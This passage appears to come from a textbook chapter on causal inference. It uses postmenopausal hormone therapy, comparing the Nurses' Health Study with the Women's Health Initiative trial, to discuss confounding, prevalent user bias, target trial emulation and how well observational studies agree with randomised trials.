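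Pearl's argument from stability works where nothing maintains the balance, because two unrelated influences that happen to cancel today probably won't tomorrow. But some systems actively maintain a balance. Suppose it rains on 20% of summer days and 80% of winter days, and the gardener runs the sprinkler on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days, regardless of rain. The lawn then gets water from at least one source on 84% of days in both seasons, so wet grass is independent of the season, and the algorithm draws contradictory arrows. If the climate changes, a gardener who wants the lawn equally green all year will adjust the sprinkler and restore the balance. Living cells regulate themselves in similar ways, so faithfulness is a less safe assumption for them than the argument about probability zero suggests.

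### More data about the wrong variable

Ramos makes a different objection to learning causes from ever larger data sets. In *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (Ramos, 2026), the true cause X of an outcome Y is never recorded. X also influences many variables that do not affect Y, and investigators gradually record more of these proxies. They test each for an association with Y and, assuming no hidden common cause, interpret any association as an effect on Y.

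As investigators record more variables, they eventually include a proxy, which is associated with Y because X influences both. With enough records, a test will almost certainly detect this association, so the probability that investigators call the proxy a cause approaches 1.

Suppose nobody had ever recorded smoking, and stained fingers had a correlation of 0.1 with lung cancer. A standard test would detect this correlation about 17% of the time with 100 records, 89% with 1,000 and practically always with 10,000. Other researchers would replicate the finding. Ramos stresses that the association is real and only the causal interpretation is false, so the problem is not one of searching through data for lucky results.

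Ramos admits that assuming the true cause is never recorded is "overly pessimistic". The result also applies to investigators who rule out hidden common causes, whereas Verma and Pearl's more general method allows for them. With that method, more records of stained fingers and cancer would not help, but recording another variable might. Suppose some people work with dyes that stain their fingers but do not themselves affect cancer. If stained fingers caused cancer, dye workers would have more of it. If they have the same rate as everyone else, stained fingers must be a collider between dye work and cancer, so they cannot cause the disease. This argument again needs faithfulness, because dye work could also protect against cancer in some other way and hide the harm.

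## Hormone therapy and checking assumptions against trials

No number of records of stained fingers and lung cancer can rule out a hidden common cause. But researchers sometimes run a randomised trial of a treatment already studied in observational data, and the two results can be compared. In one famous case, they disagreed about hormone pills for women after the menopause. According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), more than one in four American women took estrogen in the 1990s, alone or with a second hormone, progestin, partly in the belief that it prevented heart disease.

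### Nurses and volunteers

Much of the evidence for that belief came from the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976 with 121,700 nurses and surveyed them every two years. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, followed 70,533 of them after menopause for up to 20 years, during which 1,258 had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. Women taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of women who had never taken them. For estrogen with progestin, the ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.85). *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled other studies and found a similar ratio, 0.66, for the combined pills.

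The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined pills in a trial, reported in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Women's Health Initiative investigators, 2002). At 40 American centres, the investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily tablet of estrogen and progestin or to a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, mainly because of breast cancer. By then 164 of the 8,506 women in the hormone group had developed coronary heart disease, against 122 of the 8,102 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates in two groups, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). Hormones also raised the rates of stroke and blood clots and lowered those of hip fracture and colorectal cancer, while total deaths hardly differed between the groups.

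### The graph behind the first estimate

Grodstein and colleagues adjusted for age, body mass index, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, age at menopause and whether a parent had a heart attack early in life. The graph that would justify this adjustment allows these variables to influence both hormone use and heart disease, and has no dashed arc between hormone use and heart disease. The variables then meet the back-door criterion.

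Income is not on the list, and women who take hormones may be richer, see doctors more often and look after themselves in ways that no questionnaire covers. Each of these would open a back-door path. Grodstein and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that registered nurses all have medical knowledge and access to care, that users and non-users among them lived in much the same way, and that the result barely changed in more uniform groups, such as nurses who saw a doctor regularly. But adjusting for more variables moved the estimate from 0.54 with age alone to 0.61, and then to 0.64 after adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise. The study cannot show how much further adjusting for the unrecorded variables would have moved it.

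The formula that limits how much confounding Fisher's proposed gene could cause also gives a rough idea of how strong the confounding would have to be here. If confounding alone turned a true ratio of 1.29 into 0.64, some unrecorded risk factor would have to be about 3.4 times as common among the women who did not take hormones and multiply the risk of heart disease by about 3.4, even after adjustment for the recorded factors. Low income and poor habits together might conceivably do that, but it seems unlikely in a group made up entirely of nurses.

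The adjustments for high cholesterol and high blood pressure are also doubtful because hormones affect both. In the trial, hormones lowered LDL cholesterol by 12.7% and slightly raised systolic blood pressure. The analysis updated each woman's history of these conditions every two years, so for women already on hormones they are descendants of the treatment, and the back-door criterion forbids adjusting for descendants. Lower cholesterol is a likely route to a benefit, so adjusting for it would tend to hide a benefit, and this mistake cannot explain why hormones looked protective.

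### The missing first year

The graph also left out time. Most of the women on hormones had been taking them for years when a two-year follow-up began, and they entered it only if they had not yet had heart disease. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, use this study as their example of prevalent user bias, the error that comes from comparing people already taking a treatment with people who are not.

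An invented example shows how it can make a harmful pill look protective. Of 100,000 women, 1,000 have fragile arteries. Without the pill, 20% of these women and 0.1% of the others have a first heart attack each year. The pill doubles the risk for women with fragile arteries in the first year and has no other effect.

| First heart attacks | 100,000 women on the pill | 100,000 women not on it | Ratio |
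|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 499 | 299 | 1.67 |
| Second year | 219 | 259 | 0.85 |
| Both years | 718 | 558 | 1.29 |

A study that enrolled women at the start of the second year would find 15% fewer heart attacks among those on the pill, even though the pill never protects anybody. It has already harmed many of the women most at risk, so fewer of them are left to enroll. Reaching the second year in good health is a common effect of treatment and fragile arteries, and selecting on it creates an association, just as selecting small babies did.

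The two-year gap between questionnaires added to the problem. Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by what she had reported at the start of a period. If she began taking hormones a month later and had a heart attack within the year, it was counted among the non-users.

The trial's yearly results partly fit this account. The ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.78 in the first year, 1.15 in the second and 1.06 in the third. Each group had 17 strokes in the first year, but the hormone group had an excess of 70% to 90% in each of the next four. A comparison of existing users would therefore miss much of the harm to the heart but detect most of the excess strokes, and this is what happened. For stroke with the combined pills, Grodstein and colleagues found a ratio of 1.45, close to the trial's 1.41. The similar stroke ratios also count against confounding as the main explanation,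 since income and good habits ought to protect against strokes too. However, the yearly numbers are small, and the trial investigators found no significant trend over time for either disease.

Losing the first year cannot fully explain the difference either. If we drop the first year from the trial, the women on hormones still had about 14% more coronary heart disease than the others. That is a ratio of about 1.14 (interval roughly 0.87 to 1.49), which is far from 0.64.

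### Imitating the trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, used the nurses' records to study the same question as the trial. They treated the study as a sequence of small trials. In each one, they divided the women eligible at that point into those who then started estrogen with progestin and those who did not, and followed both groups from then on. They kept each woman in her group even if she later started or stopped treatment, as in the main analysis of a trial. Researchers now call this approach target trial emulation.

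| Coronary heart disease, combined hormones | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses already taking them, against never-users | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.85 |
| Nurses starting them, against nurses not starting, whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.18 |
| The same, first two years only | 1.42 | 0.92 to 2.20 |
| Randomised trial | 1.29 | 1.02 to 1.63 |

The trial's yearly counts give a ratio of 1.42 for the first two years, the same as among the nurses, though with intervals this wide the exact match is luck. Over the whole follow-up, the new estimate is closer to the trial's than the original was, but the trial's ratio is still about a third higher than the new estimate and twice the original. The standardised difference divides the gap between two estimates by its standard error, and values beyond 1.96 are unlikely to be due to chance. The standardised difference from the trial is 3.8 for the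 original estimate and 1.9 for the new one.

*Point*, an article about whom such studies should enrol, reports that results were similarly reconciled in the Women's Health Initiative, which also followed a separate group of women without assigning them a treatment. Once researchers sorted these women by how long they had taken hormones, their results agreed with the trial's.

### Confounding or a different question

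Hernán and colleagues used the same nurses, without a new measure of income, but changed whom they compared and when follow-up started. Most of the change from 0.64 to 0.96 must therefore come from the design. The first analysis estimated something like P(heart disease | taking hormones now, healthy so far), while the trial estimated P(heart disease | do(start hormones)). These quantities would differ even if every nurse had decided whether to take hormones by tossing a coin.

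A second difference is the women's age. The trial's volunteers were 63 on average, and only a third were under 60, whereas women usually start hormones around the menopause. If the effect depends on the time since menopause, studies of the two populations can correctly find different average effects. Hernán and colleagues found a ratio of 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for women who started within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the rest. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the nurses' results and the trial's disagreed.

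That seems to overstate the first of these somewhat. If the two groups had the same underlying risk, the average ratio would be about 1.03 in a population with one third recent starters and about 0.93 in one with two thirds, so changing the mix of women shifts the answer by a tenth rather than by half. The two intervals also overlap a good deal, and the trial investigators found no notable difference by age in 2002. Hernán and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they estimated the effect of staying on the pills, 0.54 against 1.20, but the interval for the first figure runs from 0.19 to 1.51.

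Some confounding may remain in the ratio of 0.96, because the reanalysis doesn't rule it out and healthier habits among the women who started therapy would lower the ratio. Still, the case shows that confounding, which critics of observational studies usually suspect first, was probably not the largest problem here.

### The warning labels

Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on the labels of all estrogen drugs. On 10 November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the FDA would begin removing it. The FDA has since approved new labels for six products, and the boxes on those labels no longer mention cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or probable dementia. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the FDA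 made the same change to three estrogen patches in October 2026, and that warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on their labels.

The decision relies on the distinction between starting hormone therapy early and starting it late. According to the law firm Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, the agencies said that starting within ten years of the menopause, or before age 60, may reduce the risk of cardiovascular disease and death. Manatt adds that the FDA consulted an informal panel instead of an advisory committee, and that none of the studies cited in support was a large randomised trial against placebo.

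The causal question is therefore narrower than it was in 2002, but the evidence is still mixed. In a review of work from 2000 to 2019, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* found fewer heart attacks among hormone users in the observational studies (a ratio of 0.79) but not in the trials, whose participants were older and sicker. The Swedish register study *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* imitated a series of trials of the products women use today. For the common estrogen tablets, with or without progestin, the ratios for cardiovascular disease ranged from 0.93 to 1.13, none significantly different from 1. Tibolone, a synthetic hormone, had a ratio of 1.52. Results like these make a large harm to recent starters unlikely and give little support to the old hope of a large benefit. JoAnn Manson, who worked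 on both analyses of the nurses, told OPB that without the boxed warning there may be more attention to how the findings "differ by age and underlying health factors". Removing the warning is a judgement about how to describe a risk to patients and does not change the trial's estimate for the women who were in it.

### Trials rest on assumptions too

Defenders of observational research sometimes object that it is unfair to treat the trial as the truth, and this trial did have problems. At some point 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking their tablets, as did 38% of those on placebo. By the sixth year, 10.7% of the placebo group had got hormones from their own doctors. To manage side effects, mostly bleeding, staff told clinic gynaecologists which tablets a woman was taking in 40% of the hormone group and 7% of the placebo group. Those gynaecologists did not record outcomes,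 and the doctors who judged the outcomes did not know which tablets the women took. But a woman who guesses her group may report chest pain differently, and most of the excess in the hormone group was in heart attacks that the women survived.

The investigators also checked the results repeatedly during the trial. Adjusting for those checks widens the confidence interval for coronary heart disease to 0.85 to 1.97, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The trial tested one tablet at one dose, so applying its results to a patch requires assuming that the two work alike.

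Some further analyses of the trial rely on the same assumptions as observational studies. When the investigators stopped counting women six months after they gave up their tablets, the ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.51. This analysis treats the women who gave up as comparable to those who carried on, and the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project shows how wrong that can be. Year-by-year ratios have a similar weakness. An earlier trial, HERS, enrolled 2,763 women who already had heart disease. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* gives the HERS ratios as 1.52 in the first year, 0.67 in the fourth and fifth, and 0.99 overall, and warns that comparing single periods loses the benefit of randomisation. The lower ratio in the fourth and fifth years may reflect a real benefit, or it may have arisen as the 0.85 did in the invented example, because the hormones had already harmed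 the most vulnerable women.

The objection is right that trials need assumptions, but the hormone trial's main assumption is better supported than its counterpart in the nurses' study. The trial's figure of 1.29 depends on nothing having influenced both a woman's assigned group and her heart, and the investigators know this because they made the assignments themselves. In the nurses' study, leaving out the arc for such a common influence relies on an opinion about why thousands of women chose their pills. Dropouts and switching do not undermine the trial's figure as the effect of being assigned the tablets, but estimating the effect of taking them requires further assumptions or bounds, as with cholestyramine.

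### How often the two agree

The RCT-DUPLICATE project (2023) tested how well observational studies match trials beyond the single case of hormone therapy. It imitated 32 randomised drug trials using three databases of American insurance claims. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* explains that the project chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules could be found in claims. Its results correlated with the trials' at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.93 among the 16 trials that the databases could imitate more closely, though the researchers made that split after seeing the results.

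*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a wider review, covering 49 studies with 106 pairs of a trial and its imitation. (This is a different Wang from the co-author of Richardson and Robins.) The correlation across these pairs was only 0.58. The standardised difference was below 1.96 in 79% of pairs, and the imitation's estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval in 69%. The two agreed on both the statistical significance and the direction of the effect in only half of the pairs. Closer imitations again matched their trials better, with a correlation of 0.83 in 62 pairs.

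On average, the imitations' estimates were close to the trials', with a ratio of 0.97 (interval 0.92 to 1.03). That is reassuring about systematic error but doesn't help much in judging a single study, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an older comparison of 29 reviews, reports a median ratio of 0.92, yet in 17.6% of comparisons the two kinds of study differed significantly, with estimates in opposite directions.

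The agreement probably looks better than a reader should expect from a new observational study, for two reasons. First, a standardised difference below 1.96 is easy to get when the intervals are wide. The reanalysis of the nurses has a difference of 1.9, with the two estimates on opposite sides of 1. Second, in every pair that Wang, Tang and colleagues included, the trial's results were already public when the imitation began, and only 17 of the 49 studies had registered a plan. They contrast this with work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 comparisons in which the observational studies came out before the trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefit, with a ratio of ratios for deaths of 1.31.

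Many of the failures come from asking a different question than the trial did. In two studies that used records of American veterans, 98.8% of patients were men, against 66% in the trial. In the RCT-DUPLICATE data, imitations were more likely to disagree with trials in which treatment began in hospital (where claims do not record it), patients had to give up their usual drugs on entry, or the drugs took a long time to work. Wang, Tang and colleagues confirmed that delayed effects matter, but their best model explained only about 10% of the variation between pairs of trials and imitations. Nobody can yet predict with much confidence from an imitation's design whether its result will match the trial's.

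Poor study design can bias an estimate more than any plausible confounder. Hansford, Islam and colleagues describe an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that allowed "immortal time", a period of follow-up in which treated patients cannot die because they had to survive it to count as treated. That analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. An analysis that imitated a trial in the same kind of data gave 1.12, which was compatible with the result of the actual trial.

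### Graphs and checklists in practice

A causal graph can help justify a result only if the analysis follows it. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed how health researchers use these graphs. According to *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, they found that many papers that used a graph did not report which variables it implied they should adjust for, and some added or dropped variables anyway. Tennant and colleagues suggested that the reason might be a lack of confidence or a fear of criticism.

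Graphs are also still uncommon in the most prominent medical journals. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, searched four of these journals and found 165 articles, including 95 in *The BMJ* and 10 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, before removing reviews and papers that had not applied a graph.

The TARGET guideline of 2025 sets a reporting standard for observational studies that imitate trials. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), who helped to write it, describe its 21 items in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*. Researchers state the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, what the treatments were and when follow-up began, and then say how they matched each part in their data. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, they should also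 name the assumptions that a causal reading needs and analyse how far the result depends on them. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, in which 70% had at least one bias that came from the design. *PLOS Medicine* asks authors to follow the guideline, as Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference*.

The checklist and the graph help catch different mistakes. Writing down the trial would have exposed the problem of existing users in the nurses' study at once, because no trial enrols people who have already taken the drug for five years and counts only what happens next. It would not have drawn attention to income, because noticing that requires asking what influences hormone use, which researchers are more likely to do when they draw a graph.

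### Testing and weighing the missing arc

Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, propose testing directly for unmeasured confounding by comparing a trial with an observational data set on the same treatment. They compute the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people in each, then repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the gap between the two differences varies by chance. If the gap is too large to be chance, they conclude that the observational data contain unmeasured confounding.

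The test's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the true effect is the same in both data sets, as hormone therapy shows. A test of this kind would have rejected the original analysis of the nurses, with a test statistic of 3.8, and accepted the reanalysis, with 1.9, even though the same factors influenced which nurses chose hormones in both analyses. A significant result therefore shows that something differs between the studies, but it takes further work to tell whether that is confounding, timing or the kind of patient. A result that isn't significant may only mean that the samples were small.

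One way to check for a hidden common cause without a trial is to look for an association between the treatment and an outcome it could not affect. If women on hormones also had fewer road accidents, that would suggest that they were more careful or better off in general. Finding no such association doesn't prove that there is no hidden common cause.

Kim, Bhattacharya and Bradley (2026), in *A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis*, accept that such assumptions can't be checked from observational data. Instead, the investigator states a probability π that ignorability, consistency and positivity all hold, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The final distribution for the effect is a mixture of the usual estimate, with weight π, and the estimate from a much looser model in which the assumptions may fail, with weight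 1 − π. The data never change π, just as the records never changed the Bayesian physician's odds between two models.

They then ask how small π could be before the conclusion disappears. In a simplified version, suppose that the effect is certainly positive if the assumptions hold, and equally likely to be positive or negative if they fail. The probability that it isn't positive is then (1 − π)/2. To bring that down to 2.5%, an investigator must be 95% sure of all the assumptions at once. Few people who study hormones, diets or air pollution could honestly claim that. The threshold depends on the looser model, and an investigator who thinks that a failure would cause only a small bias could manage with a much lower π. Kim and colleagues apply their method to the reported link between long-term air pollution and deaths from COVID-19 in American counties, where the conclusion depends on how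 much confidence one starts with.
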